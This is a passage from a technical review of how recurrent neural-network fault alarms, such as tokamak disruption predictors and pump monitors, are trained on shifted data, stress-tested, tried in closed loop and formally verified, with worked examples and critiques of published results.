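Recordings made after an alarm is put into operation are harder to use. On JET, the protection system ended many later shots long before any disruption, so nobody knows whether those shots would have disrupted. If developers label them harmless, they teach the next classifier to ignore the signs that triggered the alarm. Leaving these shots out removes many of the clearest examples of those signs.

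### Simulated data

Simulation can supply examples of events that are too dangerous to cause deliberately. Liu and colleagues trained a disruption predictor, a transformer rather than a recurrent network, on data from the EAST tokamak and added simulated disruptions for another tokamak, J-TEXT. They simulated the plasma using the physics of magnetised fluids, then calculated what J-TEXT's sensors would have measured. They took these measurements at 12 positions around the ring, so each computationally demanding simulation gave 12 training examples.

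Simulated signals are too clean, so a classifier can easily learn to tell them from real ones. Liu and colleagues used Fourier domain adaptation to reduce this difference. A Fourier transform splits a signal into waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. They kept the phases $\phi_{\text{sim}}$ from the simulation and replaced the amplitudes with the average $\bar A_{\text{EAST}}$ from real EAST disruptions:

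$$\hat x=\mathcal F^{-1}\big[\bar A_{\text{EAST}}(f)\,e^{i\phi_{\text{sim}}(f)}\big].$$

The phases contain much of the timing of events, while the amplitudes carry the typical strength and noise at each frequency. After this step they applied the CORAL penalty. The results on 1,596 real J-TEXT shots, 296 of them disruptive, were:

| Training data | Disruptions caught | False alarms | All shots classified correctly |
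|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 79% | 56% | 50% |
| EAST and untreated simulations | 92% | 73% | 39% |
| EAST and adapted simulations | 69% | 45% | 57% |

Liu and colleagues describe the rise from 50% to 57% as an improvement in accurate early warnings, but these figures are the accuracy over all shots, both disruptive and harmless. The share of disruptions caught fell by ten percentage points. Overall accuracy still rose because 81% of the shots were harmless, so the fall in false alarms outweighed the additional missed disruptions. An alarm that never went off would have scored 81%. The average of the two classes' accuracies rose only from 61.5% to 62%, so raising the alarm threshold of the original model might have achieved much the same.

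The experiment may also have used some target data, because the description of the CORAL step refers to features from real J-TEXT experiments, which would not exist for a new reactor. The simulated disruptions all began with injected impurities, so they covered only some of the ways a plasma can fail. The clearest finding is that untreated simulations greatly increased false alarms. Developers who add simulated faults should therefore test on real recordings from a machine that the simulation was not fitted to.

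### Special methods or ordinary training on varied data

It is still unclear whether methods designed for distribution shift beat careful ordinary training on varied data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no clear advantage for them on image datasets, and several of the tokamak results also favour plain methods. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.911 on JET by adding 21 shots without giving them extra weight. Zhu and colleagues softened the labels of shots from other machines, because a sequence that is dangerous on one machine may be less so on another. This raised the AUC by 0.018 to 0.026 when the training data included 20 shots from the new machine. On EAST, the resulting AUC was 0.837, below the 0.959 they reached with a better choice of shots.

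The strongest evidence for special methods comes from Shen and colleagues, whose score rose from 0.764 to 0.890 when they aligned each class separately instead of mixing the data. Zheng and colleagues gained another 0.02 to 0.03 from physics guidance with 20 EAST shots. Jia and colleagues' network, which still performed well after the wall change, also outperformed simpler versions of itself.

These comparisons may exaggerate the benefit because the ordinary alternatives were not very strong. Shen and colleagues mixed 110 EAST shots with 1,354 from J-TEXT, of which 1,166 were harmless, and Zhu and colleagues found that training on harmless shots from other machines made performance worse. Leaving those shots out, or giving the EAST shots more weight, might have narrowed the gap. Shen and colleagues also did not train on the 110 EAST shots alone, since that would have left no data for validation.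 Zheng and colleagues scored 0.876 with only 20 EAST shots and no physics guidance, although they used a different model and possibly different test shots.

None of the special methods with large reported gains used a recurrent network. For a recurrent classifier, it seems best to start with recordings from as many machines and conditions as possible, then add healthy data and any available fault data from the new machine. A special method is worth its extra complexity only if it beats this baseline on a machine not used for tuning, with the same number of new recordings and several training runs for each.

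## Stress tests and closed-loop tests

Holding out a machine or a load tests a classifier only in recorded conditions. The recordings may not include a failing sensor or a start at full load, and they usually do not include a plant reacting to the classifier's own alarms. Engineers can create such conditions, first by altering recorded traces, then in simulation and finally on the plant.

### From the operational design domain to a test plan

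The operational design domain is the declared set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. As *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out for self-driving cars, nobody can list every situation inside such a domain, so the tests have to cover the essential ones. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, describe a procedure for aviation that works equally well for a pump or a reactor:

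1. List the variables and their ranges, and merge variables that describe the same condition.
2. Remove combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety.
3. Divide each range into bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more. A cell is one combination of bins.
4. Check which cells the existing tests reach, and write new tests for the empty ones.

A large dataset can leave most of a system's domain untested. One study divided the domain of an aircraft collision-avoidance system into cells, using five variables such as the height difference and the time to closest approach. This gave 55,296,000 cells, and reducing two of the variables to a single bin each left 192,000. Removing encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, and those in which the height difference was too large to close in the time left, reduced the number to 76,416. The existing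 1.97 million rows of simulation data reached only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.6%.

The team dropped the previous advisory because it doesn't describe the current positions of the aircraft. That reduction would be unsafe for a recurrent classifier, because the classifier's score depends on its history. The test plan therefore needs variables such as the time since the last restart and the previous operating regime. Removing diverging encounters also seems risky, because a wrong advisory could turn one into a conflict.

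Covering every cell often takes too many tests. A pump monitor with five load bins, four speeds, four temperature bins, three sensor models and three states of wear has 720 cells. Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values from different variables occurs together in at least one test. A good plan might cover all 143 pairs in little more than 20 tests. However, it could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values are combined. Tests should also include both ends of each range and points slightly beyond them, because a pump rated for 100% load will sometimes run at 103%.

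Test data can match the expected mix of conditions and still miss one completely. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure the match between the expected shares $P$ and the shares in the test data $Q$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

and replace a share of zero with one in a million to keep the result finite. They suggest treating values from 0.05 to 0.15 as good. If full load makes up 1% of operation and the test data contain none of it, the divergence is only 0.08. They therefore also require a check that all relevant combinations are present.

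The test report should give the worst cell's result beside the mean, along with the number of events in each cell, because a low result in one cell can be due to chance. If a classifier's true detection rate is 90% in all 20 cells, and each cell has ten faults, there is a 77% chance that at least one cell shows seven or fewer detections. Engineers should retest the worst cell with new traces and report both results.

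### Sensor faults

To test how a classifier responds to a sensor fault, an engineer injects the fault into a recorded trace, runs the classifier on the original and altered traces, and compares the hidden states, scores and alarms at each time step. The trace should continue well past the end of the fault to show how long the classifier takes to recover.

| Fault | How to simulate it | Effect on the hidden state | What to record |
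|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Add independent random values | Fluctuates around the fault-free state | False alarms per hour at each noise level |
| Bias | Add a constant | Error builds up, then stays while the bias lasts | Smallest bias that changes a decision |
| Slow drift | Add a slowly growing offset | Error grows with the offset, slightly behind it | Offset at the first missed or false alarm |
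| Stuck value | Repeat one reading | New information from the channel stops | Missed alarms for events after the freeze |
| Dropout | Delete readings and fill the gap as the live system does | Depends on the filling rule; may jump at both ends of the gap | Longest harmless gap |
| Delay | Shift one or all channels later | All channels: same states, but late. One channel: mismatched readings for as long as the delay lasts | How late the alarm comes |
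| Timing jitter | Sample the signal at slightly wrong times | Errors only while the signal is changing | Score changes during fast events |
| Saturation | Cut off readings at the sensor's limit | Error while the true value is beyond the limit | Missed alarms in the largest events |

After any of these faults ends, the contraction factor $\lambda$ limits how long the error in the hidden state can last. Recovery may take thousands of steps if $\lambda$ is just below 1, and the error may be permanent if $\lambda$ is above 1.

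Noise and bias of the same size can have very different effects. Take a single linear unit, $h_t=\lambda h_{t-1}+wx_t$. A constant error $\varepsilon$ in the readings builds up to $w\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$. Independent noise with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ partly cancels out, and the resulting variance $v$ of the state satisfies $v=\lambda^2v+w^2\varepsilon^2$, so

$$\sqrt v=\frac{w\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}}.$$

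For $\lambda=0.95$, the effect of the noise grows to 3.2 times its one-step size, while the effect of the bias grows to 20 times. For $\lambda=0.999$, the noise effect grows to 22 times and the bias effect to 1,000 times. A classifier with a long memory can therefore pass a demanding noise test but fail when a sensor is slightly out of calibration.

Timing jitter mainly affects fast signals. For a vibration of frequency $f$ and amplitude $A$, a timing error $\Delta$ changes the reading by up to about $2\pi fA\Delta$. At 50 Hz, an error of 1 ms can change the reading by 31% of the amplitude, but the same error would barely change the reading of a temperature that drifts over minutes.

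Fault sizes should come from field experience where possible. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) draws on earlier studies that added noise of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 times the local standard deviation, for periods from under 15 minutes to over six hours, and that gradually reduced a channel to a quarter of its true value. The benchmark also keeps training faults separate from test faults. Without that separation, a network could score well just by learning to ignore one particular kind of artificial fault.

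The type of fault can matter much more than its severity. *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder* (2026) tested three networks on driving data with faults at five severity levels. Under the least damaging type of fault, the GRU's macro-F1 fell from 0.910 at the lowest level to 0.906 at the highest. Under the most damaging type, it fell from 0.497 to 0.437. Most of the loss from the most damaging type had already occurred at the lowest level, so the test should have started with smaller faults. The LSTM's scores were similar.

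A faulty sensor can do more harm than a missing one. *Robust Confinement State Classification with Uncertainty Quantification through Ensembled Data-Driven Methods* (Poels, Venturini et al., 2025) combines 26 recurrent models with 26 based on boosted trees to classify how well the plasma in TCV, a Swiss tokamak, holds its heat. In one plasma discharge, a key light sensor saturated because its gain was set too high. The recurrent models, which otherwise did slightly better during rapid changes, gave the worst results, while the trees remained accurate in the stable phases. When the team removed every model that used the sensor, both groups mostly recovered. This was a single discharge without a numerical score, but it suggests that detecting a faulty sensor and excluding the models that use it can restore much of the accuracy.

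Missing signals are common enough to need their own tests. Only about 64% of the 302 TCV shots had every signal. In the worst cases, only about 38% of the models could run, and one of the best recurrent models could run on just 16 of the 34 test shots. An alarm for HL-3, a large Chinese tokamak, fills missing channels with placeholder data. *Implementing deep learning-based disruption predictor in a shifting data environment* (Yang, Zhong and Zhang, 2024) reports that the placeholders and several other changes together raised accuracy by up to 20%, but it doesn't give the effect of the placeholders alone.

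Recurrent networks may tolerate faults better than more accurate models. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 time-series forecasting models. The GRU, the LSTM and a convolutional network were the most robust, although their accuracy on clean data was only average. Several of the models that were most accurate on clean data were among the least robust. This may be partly because the damage was measured as a percentage increase in error, and the same added error is a larger percentage for a more accurate model. Forecasting is also a different task from classification, but the result is still a good reason not to choose a network only by its accuracy on clean data.

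### Searching for the worst perturbation

Random faults rarely hit a network's weakest point. A worst-case search looks for the perturbation $\delta$ of a trace $x$ that increases the loss most:

$$\max_{\delta\in C}\;\ell(x+\delta,\,y),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi_C\big(\delta+\eta\,\nabla_x\ell\big).$$

Here $C$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_C$ moves the result to the nearest point in $C$. BPTT computes the gradient with respect to the readings instead of the weights. The search repeats the update until the classifier gives a wrong answer or the loss stops rising. It can get stuck, so engineers should start it from several random perturbations. Even if every search fails, a harmful perturbation may still exist, and ruling that out takes formal verification.

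The earlier three-step network, with a recurrent weight of 0.8 and readings of 1, 0 and 0, scored 0.601. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0.57 and each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1. Lowering only the last reading by 0.1 reduces the score to 0.580, which still raises the alarm. Lowering all three reduces it to 0.562, and the alarm is missed. This worst case is realistic because a badly calibrated sensor would produce exactly this error.

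If the recurrent weight were −0.8, the worst perturbation would lower the first reading, raise the second and lower the third. A slow temperature sensor could not produce such an error within three milliseconds. The set $C$ therefore has to keep readings within the sensor's range, limit how fast the error can change, and require agreement between channels that measure related quantities. Without these limits, engineers may spend time fixing failures that cannot happen, and the search may miss smaller, realistic errors.

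Perturbations of the same total size can affect a recurrent network differently, so a limit on total size is not enough. A spike of size 1 and a constant offset of 0.1 over 100 steps have the same Euclidean length, but in a linear unit with $\lambda=0.95$, the offset's effect builds up to about twice the spike's largest effect.

### Coverage-guided testing

Software engineers often measure which parts of a program their tests have executed. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *testRNN*, apply the same idea to the inside of an LSTM, using three measures:

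- **Cell coverage** adds up the positive entries of the hidden state to get $\xi_t^+$ and the negative ones to get $\xi_t^-$. A time step counts as covered if, in at least one test, $|\xi_t^+-\xi_{t-1}^+|+|\xi_t^--\xi_{t-1}^-|$ exceeds a threshold, meaning that the state changed sharply.
- **Gate coverage** counts the time steps at which the average forget gate exceeds a threshold, such as 0.85, in at least one test.
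- **Sequence coverage** converts the sums at successive steps into symbols and counts how many of the possible patterns have occurred. With two symbols and six steps, there are 64 patterns.

The tool starts from a training example and changes it along the gradient, choosing the size and number of changes at random. It keeps the altered example if it lies within a set distance of the original, and counts it as a failure if the network classifies it differently. Huang and colleagues don't use the coverage measures to guide these changes, so that the test cases are not designed just to raise coverage.

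They demonstrated the tool on an LSTM that processes images of handwritten digits one row at a time and classifies 98.7% of new digits correctly. The 2,000 generated test cases included misclassified digits that were close to correctly classified ones. Sharp changes in the LSTM's state were more frequent at some rows than at others. They did not try the tool on sensor traces, for which a limit on Euclidean distance would allow many impossible errors.

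Structural coverage may be only weakly related to failures. All three measures depend only on the hidden states and gates. Reversing the signs of a two-class network's output weights and output bias would therefore flip its answer to every input but leave its coverage unchanged. Ordinary programs have a related problem, since a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, disturbs the program's internal state and carries that disturbance through to the output. Stefani and colleagues note that reaching a cell of the operational design domain meets only the first of these conditions.

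Developers can still use coverage to find what the tests have missed. For example, if no test keeps the forget gates high for long, the tests provide little evidence about long memory. Developers can check whether the coverage measures predict failures in their own classifier by comparing test sets of the same size but different coverage. Equal size matters because larger sets tend to have both more coverage and more failures.

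### Why replayed traces are not enough

All the tests so far use recorded traces, which cannot react to the classifier. In operation, an alarm changes how the plant runs, which changes the readings that follow. Suppose a pump controller halves the speed whenever the classifier reports a worn bearing. The vibration falls, the classifier reports a healthy bearing, the controller restores full speed, and the cycle repeats. A replayed trace would show one correct alarm and no sign of this problem. Kates-Harbeck and colleagues write that only live operation with the alarm connected can give definitive evidence.

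A simulation closes this loop in software. At each time step, a model of the plant produces sensor readings, the classifier updates its hidden state and score, the controller chooses an action, and the plant model calculates the next state. Engineers can simulate faults that would be too dangerous to cause deliberately, but the results depend on how accurate the plant model is, especially after an alarm has moved the plant into an unusual state.

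In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control computer runs the final code while a simulator supplies the sensor signals and receives the computer's commands in real time. This can reveal late data, wrong units and errors in the converted code. Tang, Dong and colleagues built the LSTM alarm into DIII-D's control system (*Implementation of AI/Deep Learning Disruption Predictor into a Plasma Control System*, 2022). A program converted the trained network to C and automatically checked the result. In live shots, the alarm reliably ran in about 1 ms.

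Timing tests should include a cold start. On EXL-50U, Zhou and colleagues found that the network was slower for roughly the first 200 ms after start-up, while its software was still optimising itself, so they recommend running the network before each experiment. After the warm-up, only three of 10,000 measured delays exceeded 1 ms, all by a small amount.

### Searching for a violated requirement

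Falsification is an automated search for a simulated scenario in which the system breaks a requirement. The engineer writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. "Whenever a fault begins, the score must reach the threshold $\theta$ within 200 ms" becomes

$$\square\big(\text{onset}\rightarrow\lozenge_{[0,200]}\;p\ge\theta\big),$$

where $\square$ means "at all times" and $\lozenge_{[0,200]}$ means "at some time in the next 200 ms".

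The robustness score $\rho$ measures how comfortably a run meets the requirement. For $p\ge\theta$ at one moment, it is $p-\theta$. For "at some time", it is the largest value in the period, and for "at all times", the smallest. If a single fault begins at time $t_0$, then

$$\rho=\max_{0\le s\le200}p(t_0+s)-\theta.$$

A positive $\rho$ means that the run meets the requirement, and a negative $\rho$ means that it breaks it.

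A very simple recurrent alarm illustrates the search. It takes a step every millisecond, its score is $h_t=0.995\,h_{t-1}+0.005\,x_t$, and its threshold is 0.5. The reading $x$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the fault develops:

| Time the fault takes to develop | Score after 200 ms | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 50 ms | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 100 ms | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 150 ms | 0.45 | −0.05 |
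| 200 ms | 0.37 | −0.13 |

This alarm would pass a test plan with only sudden faults, but it breaks the requirement for any fault that takes more than about 120 ms to develop. The first three runs all pass, but their robustness scores fall as the faults get slower, which guides the optimiser towards the failure. In a real search, the optimiser varies many quantities together, such as the load, the fault's growth rate and a sensor's bias, and reruns the simulation after each change.

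The requirement needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms, because a classifier that always outputs 1 would meet it. A logistic output barely changes near 0 and 1, so a robustness score computed from the input to the logistic function often gives the optimiser better guidance. Engineers may also prefer a margin in milliseconds. For the slowest fault in the table, the alarm comes nearly 50 ms late, which is easier to interpret than a robustness score of −0.13.

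A failure found this way may come from an error in the plant model, so engineers should try to reproduce it on the real hardware. The share of failing runs is not an estimate of the failure rate in operation, because the optimiser is designed to find bad cases.

### Closed-loop trials

The network that runs live may differ from the one tested offline. Yang's *Real-time disruption prediction in the plasma control system of HL-2A* describes an alarm with convolutional and LSTM layers that was tested on the Chinese tokamak HL-2A. The original version took 17 ms per input, but the control system needed a result in less than 1 ms. The team cut the time to 0.3 ms by lowering the sampling rate, replacing most of the convolutional part with recurrent layers and using faster software. On archived shots, these changes lowered the detection rate from 92.2% to 88.0% and raised the share of non-disruptive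 shots with a false alarm from 2.5% to 12.1%.

The team first ran this alarm live without letting it act. Yang, Xia and colleagues report in *An interpretable, transferable and real-time disruption predictor in HL-2A* that it caught 230 of 240 disruptions (96%) but raised false alarms in 32 of 142 harmless shots (22.5%). They attribute the lower overall accuracy mainly to the smaller network and to signals that were not available live. According to Yang's slides, most of the false alarms came from minor or internal disruptions and from noise in the data acquisition system. The gas valve could have mitigated only 81.5% of the disruptions in time, compared with 91.3% for a faster injector.

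The alarm was then connected to the injectors for a few shots. In one, the faster injector received its command at 1,047 ms, the plasma density began to rise at 1,050 ms and the mitigated disruption started at 1,051 ms. In another, the gas valve received its command at 704 ms and the disruption started at 716 ms. These shots confirm that the whole chain works, but not that the alarms were right, because an injection can itself cause a disruption.

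A later trial on HL-3 used a network, not described as recurrent, that compares the plasma's behaviour with a forecast made 20 ms earlier. In *Augmenting the extrapolation capability of disruption prediction to extended parameter regimes*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) connected the network to the gas valve and counted 21 correct results in 22 valid shots. With so few shots, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 77% to nearly 100%. During earlier high-current shots, an alarm made the controller ramp the plasma current down rapidly instead of injecting gas. In one shot, the plasma still disrupted, but at 0.9 million amperes rather than the 1.4 million the team expected without the alarm.

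Retraining on shots that the protection system stopped is as difficult on HL-3 as on JET. The HL-3 team removed the last 200 ms of each such shot and labelled the rest harmless. On a machine that can survive some failures, engineers could instead ignore a random share of the alarms during low-energy runs and measure directly how often the predicted failures occur. That isn't an option for ITER at full power or for a patient.

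## Formal verification of recurrent classifiers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a classifier has a given property for every input in a stated infinite set, whereas closed-loop trials and stress tests cover only the cases that engineers try.

The property that researchers usually prove is local robustness. Take a recorded trace $x_1,\dots,x_T$ that the classifier assigns to class $y$, and let $s_k$ be the score of class $k$. The classifier has certified robustness of size $\varepsilon$ on this trace if someone has proved, for every altered trace $x'$, that

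$$\max_t\lVert x'_t-x_t\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad s_y(x')>s_k(x')\ \text{ for all }k\ne y.$$

This means that the class stays the same if no reading is off by more than $\varepsilon$. Verifiers normally compute a lower bound on the score of $y$ and an upper bound on every other score. If the lower bound exceeds all the upper bounds, the proof is complete.

Local robustness doesn't require $y$ to be correct. A classifier that labels every input "healthy" is perfectly robust. The proof also applies only close to recorded traces. If the recordings of a pump stop at 80% load, no certificate covers full load, because the readings there differ by far more than a typical $\varepsilon$.

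Certificates also usually assume exact arithmetic. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) certifies networks that compute with real numbers, not the 32-bit versions that run in practice. If a developer rounds the weights to 8 bits to fit a small chip, the rounded network needs its own proof.

### Interval propagation by hand

The simplest method replaces every number in the network with an interval. The three-step network from the BPTT example has the update $h_t=\tanh(0.8h_{t-1}+x_t)$, the score $\sigma(h_3)$ and the readings 1, 0, 0. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, the lowest state at each step comes from the lowest previous state and the lowest reading, because tanh is increasing. At step 2, the lowest state is $\tanh(0.8\times0.716-0.1)=0.441$.

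| Step | Reading | State | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.716 to 0.800 | 0.084 |
| 2 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.441 to 0.629 | 0.189 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.247 to 0.540 | 0.292 |

The final score lies between 0.562 and 0.632, which proves that no error of up to 0.1 per reading can suppress the alarm if its threshold is 0.55. No such proof is possible for a threshold of 0.57, because an error found in the stress test of this network lowers the score to 0.562.

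The intervals in this example are exact, because a single hidden unit and a new reading vary independently. With two or more units, intervals do not capture how the units vary together. If two identical units both lie between 0.716 and 0.800, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic only shows that it lies between −0.084 and 0.084. This overestimate then carries into the next step.

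Xie and Alanwar give an example in which the error grows without limit. Two linear units follow

$$h_t=0.6\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}h_{t-1}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}x_t,\qquad |x_t|\le\varepsilon.$$

Each update rotates the state and shrinks it by a factor of 0.85, so the state never gets further than $4.7\varepsilon$ from zero. But the interval for each unit reaches $2.5\,\varepsilon\,(1.2^t-1)$ in either direction after $t$ steps, which is $13\varepsilon$ after 10 steps and about $22{,}700\varepsilon$ after 50. A low contraction factor therefore doesn't guarantee that interval propagation will give useful bounds.

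### Unrolling and invariants

Unrolling the network, as in backpropagation through time, lets developers use verifiers designed for feed-forward networks. If the units are ReLUs, a solver can then either prove the property being checked or find a counterexample, given enough time. However, unrolling 32 recurrent units over 100 steps produces 3,200 units, and the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of units.

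Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid unrolling with a tool named RnnVerify. It looks for an invariant, a statement about the hidden state that is true at the start and stays true after every update. One of their examples is a single unit with $h_t=\max(0,\,h_{t-1}+x_t)$ and readings between −3 and 3. The goal is to prove that $h_t$ stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is

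$$h_{t-1}\le3(t-1).$$

The bound $h_{t-1}\le3(t-1)$ holds at $t=1$, because $h_0=0$. If it holds at step $t$, then $h_t\le3(t-1)+3=3t$, so it also holds at the next step. After five steps, the state is at most 15. RnnVerify checks each part of this argument on one copy of the network, with $t$ as an extra input, so the network it analyses is the same size for 5,000 steps as for five.

On one small network and a sequence of 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while a tool that unrolls the network had produced no answer after 24 hours.

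In the main experiment, Jacoby and colleagues trained six networks to recognise speakers. Each had about 220 units, but only two to eight of these carried a hidden state. The team chose 25 inputs, allowed errors of up to 0.01 and tried every sequence length from 2 to 20, which gave 2,850 queries. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them (67%) and left the other 931 undecided. The median time was 5.39 seconds, the mean 48.67 seconds and the longest 5,701 seconds. The number of proofs out of 25 depended heavily on the network and the length:

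| Recurrent units | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 + 2 in two layers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 + 2 in two layers | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 + 4 in two layers | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Nearly half of the 1,919 proofs come from the two smallest networks. For the network with eight recurrent units in one layer, RnnVerify proved only 64 of 475 queries, probably because its invariants allow the state to grow in proportion to time, whereas the actual values tend to level off.

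The task was also easier than most sensor problems. Each original input repeated the same 40 numbers at every step, and each proof ruled out only the speaker with the second-highest score, not the other 18. The tool handles simple recurrent networks with ReLU units, and Jacoby and colleagues left LSTMs and GRUs for later work.

### Why LSTM gates are harder

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a verifier can treat the two cases separately and be exact in each. The sigmoid and tanh functions in an LSTM have no linear segments, so splitting them into a finite number of cases doesn't make them linear. Each LSTM unit also computes three products per step, $f_t\odot c_{t-1}$, $i_t\odot g_t$ and $o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$, so for 32 units over 1,000 steps the verifier has to approximate 96,000 products.

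Linear relaxation bounds each of these products with two planes, one always below it and one always above. Because the planes are linear functions of earlier quantities, the verifier can trace them back to the readings. This preserves much of the information about how units vary together, which interval bounds discard.

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, construct the planes for LSTMs with a tool named Prover. Prover samples points on the curved surface, uses linear programming to fit the closest plane below them, and then lowers the plane by the maximum distance the surface dips beneath it. It finds this distance using calculus, so the final plane does not rise above the surface even between the sampled points.

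The closest plane for each unit doesn't always give the best limit for the whole network. Prover therefore computes five planes for each product and uses gradient descent to find the best mixture for the trace being verified. In a small example by Ryou and colleagues, the closest planes gave a lower limit of −0.11 on the correct score minus the wrong one, which leaves misclassification possible. The best mixture raised this limit to 0.01, which completes the proof.

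They tested Prover on images of handwritten digits that an LSTM reads in slices, with errors of up to 0.01 in every slice. For each network they used 100 images that it classified correctly:

| Slices | Units per layer | Layers | Proved | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 91% | 14.5 s |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 95% | 43.1 s |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 52.4 s |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 63% | 32.1 s |

Widening the network mainly increased the running time, but adding three time steps cut the success rate by almost a third. For errors in the first of seven slices, an earlier tool, POPQORN, took 2,160 seconds per image. Prover took 348 seconds, and a version of it that uses only the closest planes took 65.

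One LSTM with two layers of 50 units recognised 35 spoken words. Prover certified 46% of the recordings against errors of up to −100 decibels relative to the signal, or one hundred-thousandth of the signal's peak. Ryou and colleagues also verified a motion-sensor activity classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units and 88% accuracy. Prover again certified more inputs with mixed planes than with the closest planes.

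### Splitting intervals at selected time steps

If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into smaller cases. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, look for units whose input could be either negative or positive, because the linear approximation is usually poor there. They split the input interval at zero and recompute all later steps for each part. The linear approximation of a ReLU is then exact in both parts, and a tanh is easier to approximate.

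Their worked example starts with a lower limit of 0.18 for the correct class and an upper limit of 0.21 for the best competitor, so the result is undecided. One unit at the first time step has an input between −0.04 and 0.09. Splitting this range at zero gives limits of 0.23 and 0.19 in the positive part and 0.27 and 0.17 in the negative part. The correct class's lower limit is above the competitor's upper limit in both parts, so the original trace is certified.

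Each split doubles the work, so Lin and Hong estimate how much each such unit contributes to the correct score and split only the most influential ones. They start with the earliest time steps, because a tighter limit there improves the limits at every later step.

The experiment used 50 samples per setting and raised the permitted error in steps of 0.001 until the basic verifier failed. For networks with 16 ReLU units on images cut into 8 slices, the basic verifier failed on 43 samples at some error level, and splitting verified 24 of them. With 32 slices, splitting verified 18 of 50. For LSTMs with eight units, it verified 38 of 49 samples with two slices, but only 15 of 50 with seven.

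A rescue may be a small gain, because it only means the method succeeded at the first error size where the basic verifier failed. The certified error might be just 0.001 larger than before. Lin and Hong also kept samples that the networks misclassified, so some certificates may apply to a wrong classification.

### Star sets and exact reachable sets

A star set describes many possible states at once as

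$$\Theta=\Big\{c+\sum_i\alpha_iv_i\;:\;C\alpha\le d\Big\},$$

where $c$ is a centre, the $v_i$ are directions, and linear constraints limit how far the state can move along them. Multiplying by a weight matrix only changes $c$ and the $v_i$, which makes a star cheaper to push through a layer than a general polyhedron, as *NNV* (2020), the description of a verification tool, explains. Two units that depend on the same sensor error share the same $\alpha_i$, so the star records that they move together.

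Pal and Johnson (2023) extended this tool to LSTMs in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*. One of their networks classifies recordings of Japanese vowels, which have 12 features and 7 to 29 time steps. They report that 74.86% of the correctly classified recordings were robust when every feature at every step could change by 50% of the mean, and that checking the whole set took about one second.

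These results are probably not valid proofs. The published rule for multiplying two stars multiplies their centres but leaves their directions unchanged. For two numbers that each lie between 9 and 11, it gives a product between 98 and 102, whereas the real product can range from 81 to 121. A verifier that follows this rule could certify a network that is not robust. The percentages also look inconsistent, because robustness was lower when only the first feature could contain errors (68.21%) than when all features could. The second case includes the first, so its robustness should be no higher unless the two tests scaled the errors differently.

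*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) shows how to compute, for ReLU networks, the exact set of states that a closed loop can reach. The representation of this set includes an on/off variable for each ReLU whose input could have either sign. To limit computation, the user can cap the number of these variables and approximate the remaining units. The method can also work backwards to find all starting states that lead to a dangerous one, which could suggest scenarios for a closed-loop test. However, the plant in the loop is modelled by a recurrent network fitted to data, so a safety proof applies to the real plant only as far as that network is accurate.

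### Long traces

Most of these experiments use sequences of fewer than 50 steps, while a five-second tokamak shot sampled every millisecond has 5,000. Long traces are difficult to verify because the verifier carries its approximation error into the next step along with the state, so the error can grow even when the effect of earlier inputs on the network's state fades.

Xie and Alanwar constructed an LSTM with two hidden units that shows how severe this can be. The network contracts, and its actual states stay within a range proportional to $\varepsilon$. Yet for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, the interval eventually becomes at least 0.94 wide, nearly half of an LSTM hidden state's possible range. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller only delays this by a roughly fixed number of steps. In the LSTMs and GRUs they trained, the intervals stopped being informative after a few dozen steps. Zonotopes,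 which are symmetrical sets that record shared sources of error much as stars do, remained useful for longer when given more memory.

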